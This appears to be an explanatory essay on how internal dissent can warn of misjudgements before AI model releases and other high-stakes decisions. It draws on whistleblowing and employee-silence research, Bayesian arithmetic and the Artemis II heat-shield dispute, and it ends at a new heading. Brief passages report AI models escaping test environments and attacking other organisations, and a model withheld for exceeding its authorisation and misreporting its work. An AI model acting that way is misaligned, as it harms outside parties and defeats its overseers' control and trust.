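# Internal dissent as an early warning before high-stakes decisions, and its place in AI release processes

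## What internal dissent is and where it can enter a release decision

Internal dissent occurs when someone inside an organisation expresses disagreement with a decision or with the risk assessment behind it. In 2026 two employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest AI models during testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that the executives set the warnings aside to meet release deadlines, and that the models later escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations.

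### Disagreement about risk and reports of misconduct

The OpenAI employees disputed a judgement about how much monitoring the tests needed and whether it was worth a delay. Most research on people who speak up at work is instead about whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can stop it. The definition that later researchers have used most comes from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which says that current or former members of an organisation blow the whistle when they disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people who may be able to act.

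Near and Miceli take their sense of "illegitimate" from the sociologist Max Weber. A practice is legitimate when members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to carry it out. Some firms once required employees to buy the firm's own products, and lost that authority when employees stopped accepting the rule. If a member merely dislikes a legitimate action and suggests a better one, Near and Miceli count this as another form of dissidence rather than whistleblowing. Judging whether a model is safe enough to release normally falls within a developer's authority, so an engineer who thinks the judgement wrong often has no illegitimate act to report. The distinction is less clear when the danger is grave. An engineer who tells a regulator that a lawful release could kill people is blowing the whistle without alleging that anyone broke a rule.

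Organisations tend to build their reporting channels for misconduct, largely because an investigator can resolve that kind of report. Someone who alleges fraud names an act that can be compared with a rule. The investigator collects documents, interviews those involved, decides whether someone broke the rule and closes the case. When two engineers disagree about risk, they may accept all the same facts and differ only on how likely the harm is, or on how much of it the company should tolerate. Fact-finding can't settle that disagreement, and a compliance lawyer is poorly placed to try. Near and Miceli described a dilemma for any organisation that receives a complaint: the information may be valuable, but condoning challenges to a manager's right to decide may push the organisation into chaos. The dilemma is sharper when the manager did have the right to make the decision being challenged.

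OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates reports of misconduct from concerns about AI safety. The company investigates reports of misconduct, with an acknowledgement due within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. It prefers that employees raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings and launch reviews. If a disagreement remains unresolved, an employee can escalate it to a higher level of authority. Compliance staff then check with experts whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. OpenAI does not treat this check as a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. Intent can change which process applies, because the company lists noncompliance with its safety framework as a safety concern and an intentional violation of its AI policies as misconduct.

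Some organisations go further and provide for formal dissent: a recorded disagreement that the organisation's own rules oblige someone to review and answer.

### Exit, voice and the audience for dissent

Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a state can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. He defined voice broadly, as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from," a situation the person objects to (quoted in Heins 2020), and he included efforts to stir up public opinion. For a release decision, it is more useful to define voice narrowly, as raising a concern with someone who could act on it. Silence is withholding a concern.

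When people can either leave or speak up, loyalty is what makes them speak up, according to the summary of Hirschman's argument in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* (Levine, 2013). They need some such motive because the time and effort of speaking up often outweigh anything the individual can hope to gain, even where there is no retaliation (punishment for raising a concern). Frequently, one person speaking alone achieves nothing, and several have to speak together.

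Exit also does harm, some of it to those who stay. In a passage that Heins quotes, Hirschman recalled that most young Jews, himself among them, emigrated after Hitler took power and left a severely weakened community behind. He suspected that the book grew out of a repressed sense of guilt. The stakes in a company are far lower, but a researcher who resigns over one release will not be there to question the next. Decision-makers also learn little from a resignation without a stated reason, since people also leave because they are tired or want more money or a better job.

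The communication scholar Jeffrey Kassing built on Hirschman's work to model how employees choose to express dissent in *Articulating, antagonizing, and displacing* (1997). *Who can afford to dissent at work?* (Ak, Turkmenoglu and colleagues, 2024) describes the three audiences he distinguished. Upward dissent goes to supervisors and managers, and employees choose it when they expect to come across as constructive. Lateral dissent goes to co-workers, typically when people lack a channel or fear that a manager would see them as adversaries. Displaced dissent goes to family and friends outside the organisation. It lowers the risk of retaliation, and Kassing took it as a sign that the employee has already left psychologically.

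Only upward dissent goes to people who have the power to change a decision. A whole team can agree over lunch that a safeguard is weak while nobody above them hears of it. Displaced dissent is lost altogether. Kassing and DiCioccio surveyed full-time employees in a variety of organisations and found more displaced dissent among younger people, less experienced people and non-managers. Ak and colleagues surveyed 240 employees in the Turkish textile industry and found that those with stronger networks at work dissented more. Their study covers one industry in one country, but both results suggest that a newcomer who spots a problem is less likely to give warning of it than a well-connected colleague.

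Kassing's displaced dissent does not cover dissent to journalists and regulators, who, unlike the outsiders it does cover, can put pressure on the organisation. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported these fears in November 2026, before either company had released the models. An executive may well learn of a concern this way, but by then it is public and harder to discuss calmly.

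### Misjudgements and bad outcomes

A misjudgement is a decision that was wrong given the evidence available inside the organisation at the time, whatever the outcome. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance that a release causes serious harm. If its own evidence indicates a 5% chance, releasing the model is a misjudgement, even though about 95 in 100 such releases will cause no serious harm. Releasing at a 0.5% chance is sound, although about one such release in 200 will still cause serious harm.

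A company that judged its dissenters by outcomes would therefore dismiss 95 of every 100 justified objections in the first case. A false alarm is an objection to a sound decision, and the absence of a disaster does not show that the decision was sound. The strength of dissent as evidence depends on how many times more often it appears when a decision is wrong than when it is right, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

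The standard "available inside the organisation" is demanding because evidence counts even if it sat in one tester's notes and never reached the executive who decided. The organisation can misjudge even if she reasoned well from what she had. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI invites employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was well meant, soundly reasoned and informed by real debate. If it was, OpenAI tells them, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is a fair test of the people who decided but a weaker test of the decision, because a careful debate can rest on a report from which somebody has dropped the worrying result.

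By the same reasoning, the escape of OpenAI's models does not prove that the executives misjudged. The emails are more direct evidence on that question, since they record what people inside the company already suspected during the tests.

### The shape of a release decision

A release decision is the decision to make an AI model available to the public or for wide use inside the company. The names of the bodies involved vary by developer, but the process generally starts with tests. The developer then writes a risk report, which assesses how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards are adequate. The process then moves to advisers, executives and the board. People can disagree at every stage, though about different things.

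| Stage | What it produces | What people may disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Measurements of the model's abilities, its behaviour and the strength of its safeguards | Whether the tests were hard enough, and whether anyone skipped one that mattered |
| Risk report | A written conclusion about danger and safeguards | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |
| Advisory group | A recommendation to release, to test further or to add protection | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
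| Executive decision | Approval, delay or refusal | How to weigh the risk against the schedule and the competition |
| Board oversight | Scrutiny of what the executives decided | Whether they had good reason to depart from the advice |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a worked example. Staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. The *Preparedness Framework* itself allows leadership to reject the recommendation and gives a committee of the board oversight of the decisions.

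Two capability thresholds determine how much protection a model needs. At "High" capability, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. At "Critical" capability, they must also do so during development. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time, based on further tests of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. *Path to Astra* announced that the model required stronger safeguards. Such tests can settle many questions, but not what "sufficiently" means, so two careful people may accept every result and still disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

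The process is also changing. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a model moving from research in closed test environments to use by employees and then to use by outsiders, with a safety review before each move. The advisory group and the board committee may look at the resulting judgements, but the document doesn't specify how many they see.

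These earlier reviews matter for dissent because a model can cause harm before its public launch. The models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still being tested, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A channel that opened only when a company was about to release a model would not have helped anyone worried about those tests.

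The process can also end without a release, as it did in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. The version of Frenkel and colleagues' story printed in DT Next attributes the decision to security concerns that the company's own researchers had raised.

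### Five steps from noticing to action

A concern works as a warning only if it gets through five steps before the decision falls.

1. Someone notices. A person inside the organisation sees something that bears on the decision, such as an odd test result or a safeguard that fails under pressure.
2. That person forms a view. She concludes that the decision, or the assessment behind it, is wrong. Near and Miceli listed unambiguous evidence among the things that lead observers to judge an activity wrongful, and evidence about the risks of a new model is often ambiguous.
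3. She says it, to someone who could act or pass it on.
4. Other people carry it intact to the decision-maker. Each summary on the way up is a chance to lose something: "we have not shown that this safeguard works" can turn into "some questions remain about safeguards".
5. The decision-maker acts on it. Acting need not mean agreeing. She may delay the release, order another test, or reject the objection for reasons she is willing to state.

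The research models cover parts of this route. Kassing's model starts with a triggering event, covers the personal, relational and organisational influences on the choice of audience, and ends when the employee expresses the dissent. Near and Miceli's model has four decisions: the observer decides whether the activity is wrongful and whether to report it, and the organisation then decides whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. Neither model has a separate stage for getting the dissent from the speaker to the decision-maker, perhaps because a complaint about wrongdoing often goes to an office set up to receive it. A doubt about a test result, however, may have to pass through several layers of management and two or three documents. The OpenAI warnings of 2026 bypassed those layers because the employees wrote directly to top executives, but the warnings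 failed at the fifth step.

The chance that a concern gets through all five steps is the product of its chances at each step, given that it got through the previous ones. If each of those chances is 80%, the overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the company then persuaded every worried employee to speak, but changed nothing else, the overall chance would rise only to 41%.

The steps also influence one another, because how an organization responds to dissent affects who raises it later. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees, in which about 65% of 12,000 randomly selected people took part. About 80% of respondents put the belief that reporting would do some good among their two most important motives, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. In related studies, people who had seen managers' attitudes change were more willing to complain again, and retaliation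 made little difference. The respondents were thinking of wrongdoing, and self-reported motives are imperfect evidence of what people would do. Still, if disagreements about risk work in a similar way, a developer that doesn't respond to dissenters should expect to hear from fewer of them each time, even if it never punishes them.

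## How much a disagreement tells the decision-maker

### What one objection is worth

When an objection reaches the decision-maker in time, she has to decide how far it should change her mind. She can work this out from the likelihood ratio and how often the company misjudges its decisions.

In an invented example, a company misjudges 5% of its major decisions. Its expert objects in writing before 60% of the misjudgements and 15% of the sound decisions, so the likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. Over 2,000 decisions, the company gets 100 wrong and 1,900 right, and the expert objects to 60 of the wrong ones and 285 of the right ones. An objection therefore raises the chance of misjudgement from 5% to 60 in 345, or about 17%. The expert does not object to the other 1,655 decisions, of which 40 are misjudgements, so the absence of an objection lowers the chance to about 2.4%.

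The same calculation is quicker in odds. The company starts with odds of 1 to 19 that a decision is wrong, and the objection multiplies them by 4, giving 4 to 19, or about 17% again. The result depends a good deal on the starting odds. If the company misjudged only 1% of some kind of routine decision, the same objection would raise the chance of error to about 4%. If it misjudged 20% of its decisions about unfamiliar technology, the objection would raise the chance to 50%.

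About five in six of the expert's objections are false alarms. A manager who remembers this may stop reading his memos, even though an objection means that something is more than three times as likely to be wrong. An expert who objected to everything would have objected before every disaster, but his objections would carry no information because his likelihood ratio would be 1. A colleague who objected less often, before 30% of misjudgements and 2% of sound decisions, would miss more errors, but his objection would raise the chance of a misjudgement to 44%.

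If fear cuts both of the expert's rates to a fifth of their earlier values, to 12% and 3%, the ratio is still 4 and an objection still raises the chance to 17%. But silence now lowers the chance only to about 4.6%, from the 5% that the decision-maker started with, so the absence of objections gives her almost no reassurance. Over 2,000 decisions, she also gets 12 correct warnings instead of 60.

But fear need not affect both rates equally. It may mainly stop people with weak doubts from objecting, which makes the remaining objections stronger evidence. Or it may mainly stop the people closest to the evidence, such as junior testers, while secure colleagues with little evidence keep objecting. The last two rows of the table are invented examples of these cases.

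| Situation | Misjudgements that draw an objection | Sound decisions that draw one | Chance of misjudgement after an objection | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People object freely | 60% | 15% | 17% | 2.4% |
| Fear cuts both rates to a fifth | 12% | 3% | 17% | 4.6% |
| Fear mostly stops weak objections | 30% | 3% | 34% | 3.7% |
| Fear mostly stops the best informed | 6% | 5% | 5.9% | 4.9% |

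### Two objectors are rarely twice the evidence

If a second expert with the same rates also objects, and the two are fully independent, the decision-maker can multiply the odds by 4 again. The odds of misjudgement become 16 to 19, a chance of about 46%. Independence here means that among misjudged decisions, one expert's objection makes the other's no more likely, and that the same holds among sound decisions.

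Colleagues' judgments are seldom independent. They read the same test report and learned the same methods, and they have probably talked. If the report contains a mistake that makes a safe model look dangerous, it will mislead both of them. If, once the first expert has objected, the second also objects in 80% of misjudged cases and 60% of sound ones, the second objection has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33 and raises the chance of a misjudgment from 17% to about 22%. If the second expert just signs the first one's memo, the chance stays at 17%. A letter with ten signatures can therefore be weaker evidence than two memos from people who worked from different data.

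If a second, independent expert has also looked at the question and has no objection, the chance falls from 17% to about 9%. A decision-maker who sees one objection therefore needs to know how many people looked at the question.

### When a delay is worth its cost

With a 17% chance of misjudgement, the decision is still probably sound, and whether the objection justifies a delay depends on the stakes. Suppose a delay would certainly reveal any misjudgement and allow the company to correct it. If *p* is the chance of misjudgement, *H* the harm that the correction would prevent and *C* the cost of the delay, then delaying is better on average when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. In the example, *H* must be more than about 5.7 times *C* with one objector, about 41 times with none, and about 2.2 times with two independent objectors.

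If a week's delay costs $10 million, one objection justifies the delay when the company expects a misjudgement to cost more than about $57 million. If nobody objects, the delay is justified only when the company expects a misjudgement to cost more than about $414 million. The same memo can therefore be a good reason to delay a release that the company could never undo, but a poor reason to delay one that it could reverse the next morning.

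The threshold is higher if a delay might not catch the error. If it would do so only half the time, the harm has to be about 11.5 times the cost of the delay. The threshold for serious harm is also higher because a misjudged release doesn't always end badly, which makes *H* an average. If one misjudged release in 20 causes serious harm, that harm has to be about 115 times the cost of the delay, even if the delay would always catch the error. For a model that could help someone kill many people, the harm may still easily exceed that threshold.

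### What researchers have measured

Replacing the invented rates with real ones is difficult. Someone would have to take a large set of decisions, including ones that turned out well, establish which were misjudgements given the evidence available at the time, and find every objection. Each published study covers only part of this, and most are about misconduct.

Drug approval is the closest parallel to a release decision, because the reviewers disagree about risk. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found at least one recorded disagreement in the files of 42 (24%) of all 174 novel drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015. In 12 files (7%), people disagreed about whether to approve the drug. In 35, they disagreed about the terms of approval, such as safety warnings or further studies. Of 155 instances of disagreement,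 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline, and the rest crossed disciplines or involved the agency's leaders. This fits the point about shared information, because a statistician and a physician can read the same trial and notice different problems.

If nearly all of these approvals were sound, the false-alarm rate among them for recorded objections to approval was at most about 7%. But the study left out drugs that the agency refused, so it would miss any objections that kept a good drug off the market. MacGregor and colleagues did not check whether the disputed drugs did worse later, so their figures can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. Such a check would be hard to interpret, because the agency attached a follow-up study or a risk-management plan to 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute, and those precautions may have prevented some of the harm that the objectors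 expected.

*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, cites work by Carpenter and colleagues, who found that approvals clustered just before regulatory deadlines and that these approvals were associated with more safety problems after the drugs went on sale. Comparing later safety problems between disputed and undisputed approvals would be far more useful than another count of disagreements.

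Even then, people would argue over which objections were false alarms. The agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after its statistical and clinical reviewers reached very different conclusions about it. A later paper, *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space*, argues that the critical statistical review got several key inferences wrong and that the favourable clinical review went too far in discounting one of the two trials. Deciding whether the statistical objection was a false alarm would therefore require taking a side in the dispute.

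Counts of how often an agency overrules its advisers have the same limitation. The US Food and Drug Administration went against its outside advisory committees in 25 of 207 votes (12%) on initial approvals between 2010 and 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. That rate measures how often the two disagreed but doesn't show who was right.

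Dissent on corporate boards can reflect suspected misconduct or a difference in business judgement. Since 2004 China has required listed companies to disclose how independent directors vote. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, used these disclosures to collect 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. Dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings, and in over two-thirds of the cases the dissenter was alone. About 30% of the proposals concerned investments, mergers and restructuring, where a director may simply think the plan is bad. Many others concerned the company's accounts or deals with related parties, where the worry is often that insiders are taking money from shareholders.

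The dissenters rarely stopped a proposal, since 92% passed, but their votes did carry information. Dissent was more common at firms that performed poorly and at firms that were owed large sums by related parties. Share prices fell by roughly 2.0 to 2.6% around the announcement of the votes, so investors treated them as bad news. The regulator was also more likely to sanction these firms afterwards than similar firms without dissent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dissenting vote almost always triggered an investigation, and some of the sanctions may have resulted from that scrutiny rather than from greater wrongdoing.

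Jiang and colleagues also show how much the rate of dissent depends on the director. They compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between them could not come from the proposal. Directors in their first term, who still needed management's support for reappointment, had about 20% lower odds of dissenting than those in their second and last term. Lawyers dissented most and the heads of other companies least. Ma and Khanna, in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that Chinese directors dissented more once the chair who had appointed them had left, or in the 60 days before a chair's departure. Objecting had become less risky in those 60 days, though the proposals may have been no worse. An executive who gets more objections from one team than from another may likewise be seeing a difference in how safe the two teams' members feel.

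Work on internal hotlines also suggests that few objections can be a bad sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports that people had made to more than 1,000 listed US companies through one provider's systems. Firms with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This favours the explanation that reports help managers fix problems early over the explanation that they mainly reflect how many problems a firm has.

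*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes for an earlier version of the study. A firm whose use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. These are modest correlations. Firms with weaker governance used their systems less, so good management may explain both the greater use and the fewer lawsuits.

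The reports were also mostly about misconduct and treatment at work. Human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of them, and workplace safety made up 8.1%. The study supports the idea that managers should worry when a reporting channel receives few reports, but it doesn't estimate how informative a single objection to a product launch is.

### Hindsight and the cases that drop out of sight

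In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) took all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who had exposed each one. In a 2007 working paper on the same study, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud had found only 35%.

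This is good evidence that employees know things that official monitors miss. But it concerns only misconduct, and because it covers only frauds that came to light, it cannot show how many employees suspected a fraud and kept quiet, or how many accused an honest company. However, in frauds against the government, financial rewards for whistleblowers affected detection without increasing frivolous suits. At least for fraud, then, a company or government may be able to get more correct warnings without many more mistaken ones.

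Studies of disasters have a worse version of the same gap. In the invented example, investigators who examined only the 100 misjudgements would find an objection before 60 of them and could truthfully report that the company had ignored a warning in most cases. They would miss the 285 objections in the files on the 1,900 sound decisions, so they couldn't calculate the likelihood ratio. They might then recommend that the company act on every objection, even though five in six are false alarms.

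Investigators also search harder after a disaster. They read years of email and interview everyone who attended the meetings. Nobody does this for a release that went smoothly. Even a comparison between failures and successes will therefore overstate how much more often people objected before the failures, unless the researcher investigates both in the same way.

Hindsight bias adds to the problem, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. A memo full of qualifications reads like a clear warning after an accident but seems fussy after a success. After an accident, colleagues also remember having been more worried than they were. A dated record of people's views, with probabilities attached, protects against this because nobody can revise it later.

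The opposite mistake is to overlook objections that prevented harm. If a company cancels a release because of an objection, the harm never happens and the objection can look like a false alarm. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is an example, since nobody can observe what the released model would have done. In a better study, researchers would choose which decisions to examine before anyone knew the outcomes, search every file equally thoroughly, and have people who didn't know the outcomes judge whether each decision was sound.

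### The Artemis II heat shield

In 2026 a well-documented disagreement of this kind played out in public, and both sides had stated their positions before the outcome. In 2022 NASA's Artemis I mission had sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon. The capsule survived, but its heat shield came back with chunks missing. The shield is made of Avcoat, a material that should char and burn away gradually. NASA's engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. The next capsule, for the crewed Artemis II, already had a shield of nearly the same kind. NASA decided to keep that shield and change the re-entry path to reduce the time at high temperature.

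Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, thought NASA should not fly Artemis II. Chang (2026) reports in *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission* that Camarda's hunch was a 1-in-20 chance of disaster. Dan Rasky, a heat-shield engineer who had retired from NASA in December 2025, called the decision to fly reckless. In Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, the engineer Ed Pope put the risk of the shield failing at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50, but said the mission would probably succeed. A person can expect a safe landing and still think the risk is far too high.

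Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had reviewed NASA's investigation and came to support the flight. In *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw* (Wattles, 2026), he called it a "deviant heat shield" but said NASA understood the problem. He accepted Camarda's central technical point, that NASA had no physics-based model of how the material breaks. But he thought such a model was close to impossible and that NASA had found a reasonable substitute. NASA's simulations assumed that Avcoat would crack and lose a layer whenever it reached a certain temperature, and enough of the shield survived across many simulated re-entries. Camarda replied that NASA couldn't call this a worst case without understanding how the damage happened.

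The two men therefore agreed on many of the facts but differed over how much certainty a crewed flight required. The decision also depended on how bad a delay would be. At Camarda's estimate of a 1 in 20 chance of losing the crew, a delay would be worthwhile if losing the crew were more than 20 times as bad as the delay, provided that a replacement shield removed the risk. NASA disputed that a replacement would do so, telling Wattles that changing how it made the Avcoat blocks would bring new uncertainties.

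*Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026) describes a meeting at NASA headquarters on 8 January. By Camarda's account, the agency's head began by declaring the decision final. Camarda pointed to a figure from a 2019 laboratory test in which Avcoat had already cracked and shed material. When someone called this easy to overlook, a senior official added, "Hindsight is 20/20." Camarda rejected this excuse, arguing that a good researcher looks for odd results in any test. To judge how strong a warning the figure was, we would need to know how many equally odd results came from tests of parts that later worked perfectly. If there were hundreds, the 2019 figure was a weak warning, even if it looked striking after Artemis I.

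Olivas and Camarda also disagreed about whether people at NASA felt free to object. Olivas told Chang that he had tried to be available to any engineer who was afraid to object, and that none had come forward. He thought the culture had changed greatly since NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Camarda wrote that NASA staff and contractors were afraid to speak publicly, that Rasky would not do so until he had retired, and that the leader of the independent review team had told its members early on that there would be no dissenting opinions. If Olivas was right about the culture, the lack of objectors was some reassurance. If Camarda was right, it was nearly worthless, as in the example where fear cuts both rates to a fifth. In that case, a unanimous report would also count for less than agreement among the same number of independent reviewers. Similarly, Camarda and Rasky count for less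 than two independent critics because they made the same argument and appeared together on television.

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and landed safely on 10 April. *NASA on Track for Future Missions with Initial Artemis II Assessments* (NASA, 2026) reported that the heat shield had lost fewer and smaller pieces than on Artemis I. *NASA: Artemis II heat shield had 9 char-loss spots* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reported that later analysis found nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I. By October, *Rigorous Analysis Confirms NASA’s Artemis II Heat Shield Performance* (NASA, 2026) concluded that the shield had performed as expected, although tests on samples of the material were continuing.

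The count of damaged spots is much better evidence than the safe landing, because the two sides had made different predictions about it. Camarda wrote that changing the trajectory "would do little to prevent spallation" (chunks breaking away). He reasoned that 40 to 45% of the medium and large pieces lost on Artemis I had come off during the first burst of heating, before the part of the flight that NASA blamed. He also thought the new shield was more prone to spallation than the old one. Howard Hu, NASA's Orion programme manager, had forecast some loss but less than on Artemis I, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. The damage fell by more than a factor of ten. Camarda was wrong on this point, and NASA's correct prediction should raise confidence in the analysis behind its decision.

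Later events gave more support to an earlier dissent. Camarda wrote that engineers filed a dissenting opinion when the programme abandoned an older honeycomb design after a test flight in 2014, and that programme leaders dismissed it. Apollo's engineers had used honeycomb because they expected solid blocks of Avcoat to crack, and on Artemis I the blocks did crack. The cracking supports the objection but doesn't prove that choosing blocks was a mistake.

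The safe landing is much weaker evidence of whether the risk was acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that NASA's confidence amounted to a risk of 1 in 1,000. A safe return then had a 99.9% chance if NASA was right and a 95% chance if Camarda was. Someone who gave the two estimates equal weight before the flight should give NASA's about 51% afterwards. That weight would rise only to about 56% if the alternative were Pope's most pessimistic figure, 1 in 5.

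The loss of the crew would have been far more informative, because it was 50 times as likely on Camarda's estimate as on the illustrative one for NASA. The same person would then have moved to 98% in Camarda's favour. Even that would not have proved a misjudgement, because 1-in-1,000 accidents sometimes happen. Each safe flight is much weaker evidence, and it would take about 46 in a row to favour NASA's estimate over Camarda's by ten to one. This shield will never fly that many times, because NASA has changed the design for Artemis III.

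## Why people who see a problem stay silent

No NASA engineer came to Danny Olivas with an objection to the Artemis II flight, but the number of objections raised can't show how many people kept one to themselves. Researchers have mostly studied silence by asking employees what they didn't say and why.

### What employees hold back

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people who worked full-time in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries while studying part-time for a business degree. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise with a superior an issue they thought important. About half said they were generally comfortable raising concerns, and 23% said they were not comfortable at all.

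The interviewees most often kept quiet about the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%) and about problems in how the organisation worked (35%). Fewer had withheld disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5%) or an ethical concern (20%). A dispute over a release can involve several of these topics, because an engineer who calls a test weak is also criticising the colleague who designed it. One man at a not-for-profit organisation said he and his colleagues generally didn't tell project directors about "holes in the research process".

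Most people gave more than one reason for their silence.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| They were inexperienced, new or low in rank | 32.5% |
| Others would see them as troublemakers or complainers | 30% |
| The organisation was hierarchical or unsupportive | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They might lose a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
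| It would upset or harm someone else | 20% |
| Their supervisor was distant or unsupportive | 20% |

More people worried about their reputation than about formal punishment. Milliken and her co-authors suggest a reason, in a passage they call speculative. Once colleagues think of someone as a troublemaker, they trust her less and leave her out of discussions. She then gets less help, does her job less well and misses promotions, although no manager decided to punish her. A rule against retaliation would therefore not protect her.

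The sample was small and fairly young. The interviewers asked about times people had kept quiet but not about comparable times they had spoken up, so some of these reasons may have been just as common when people did speak up. The 85% includes anyone who had stayed silent even once, so it doesn't measure how often people stay silent.

### How a whole organisation goes quiet

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew of the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, had given the name "organisational silence" to this widespread withholding of information about potential problems, and argued that its causes lie largely with management.

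*Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of their argument, starts with managers' fear of bad news. People dislike negative feedback, and managers find it less credible and more threatening when it comes from a subordinate. Many managers also hold unspoken beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Managers with these beliefs keep decisions to themselves and seldom ask for criticism. If an employee objects to a plan, they assume the plan threatens her personally. Employees then compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless.

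People can conclude on poor evidence that objecting is risky. If someone objects to a policy and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues may blame the objection even if she would have missed it anyway. The belief is then hard to correct, because if everyone stays silent, no one can see whether objecting is safe. Executives may also mistake the silence for agreement.

Morrison and Milliken proposed a theory but did not test it. They expected more silence in organisations with many layers of management, and in those whose top managers had worked together for a long time. They cited an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. The survey is evidence that the problem is common, but not of what causes it.

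Later interviews support the idea that senior managers influence whether employees speak up. James Detert and Linda Treviño drew on 89 interviews in four units of a large high-tech company, according to *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Psych Safety's online summary of their study. When employees explained their beliefs about speaking up, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss. An approachable team leader may therefore not be enough if the vice-president above her is known for shouting at people.

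### Unspoken rules

Some people stay silent without having seen anyone suffer for speaking up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They interviewed employees of a large corporation, then surveyed people elsewhere to see whether they held the same beliefs. In two further studies, they developed questionnaires for five of the beliefs and found that the answers helped predict silence beyond what other measures could.

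Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”* lists the five rules with examples:

- Anyone who helped to create a process will take offence at criticism of it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You shouldn't raise problems with your boss in front of people who are more senior still.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of the group by raising something without warning.
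- Speaking up is bad for your career.

The rule about solid data is especially harmful to early warning. A tester who gets an odd result on Monday may still be trying to explain it when the company decides on Thursday. The rules about embarrassing the boss make a launch review a poor place to raise an objection for the first time, because the tester's manager and the manager's superiors are likely to be there.

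People who follow these rules may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that unwillingness to speak can come as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. A staff survey limited to fear would miss them. It is less clear whether the rules cause the silence, since someone who has kept quiet for years may adopt a rule to justify it.

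Milliken's interviewees most often gave low rank as their reason for staying silent, and some experimental evidence supports that explanation. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. They concluded that feeling powerless is a key cause of silence, as NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports. The effect was much weaker when people thought their supervisor was open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up*.

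### The hospital teams that reported more errors

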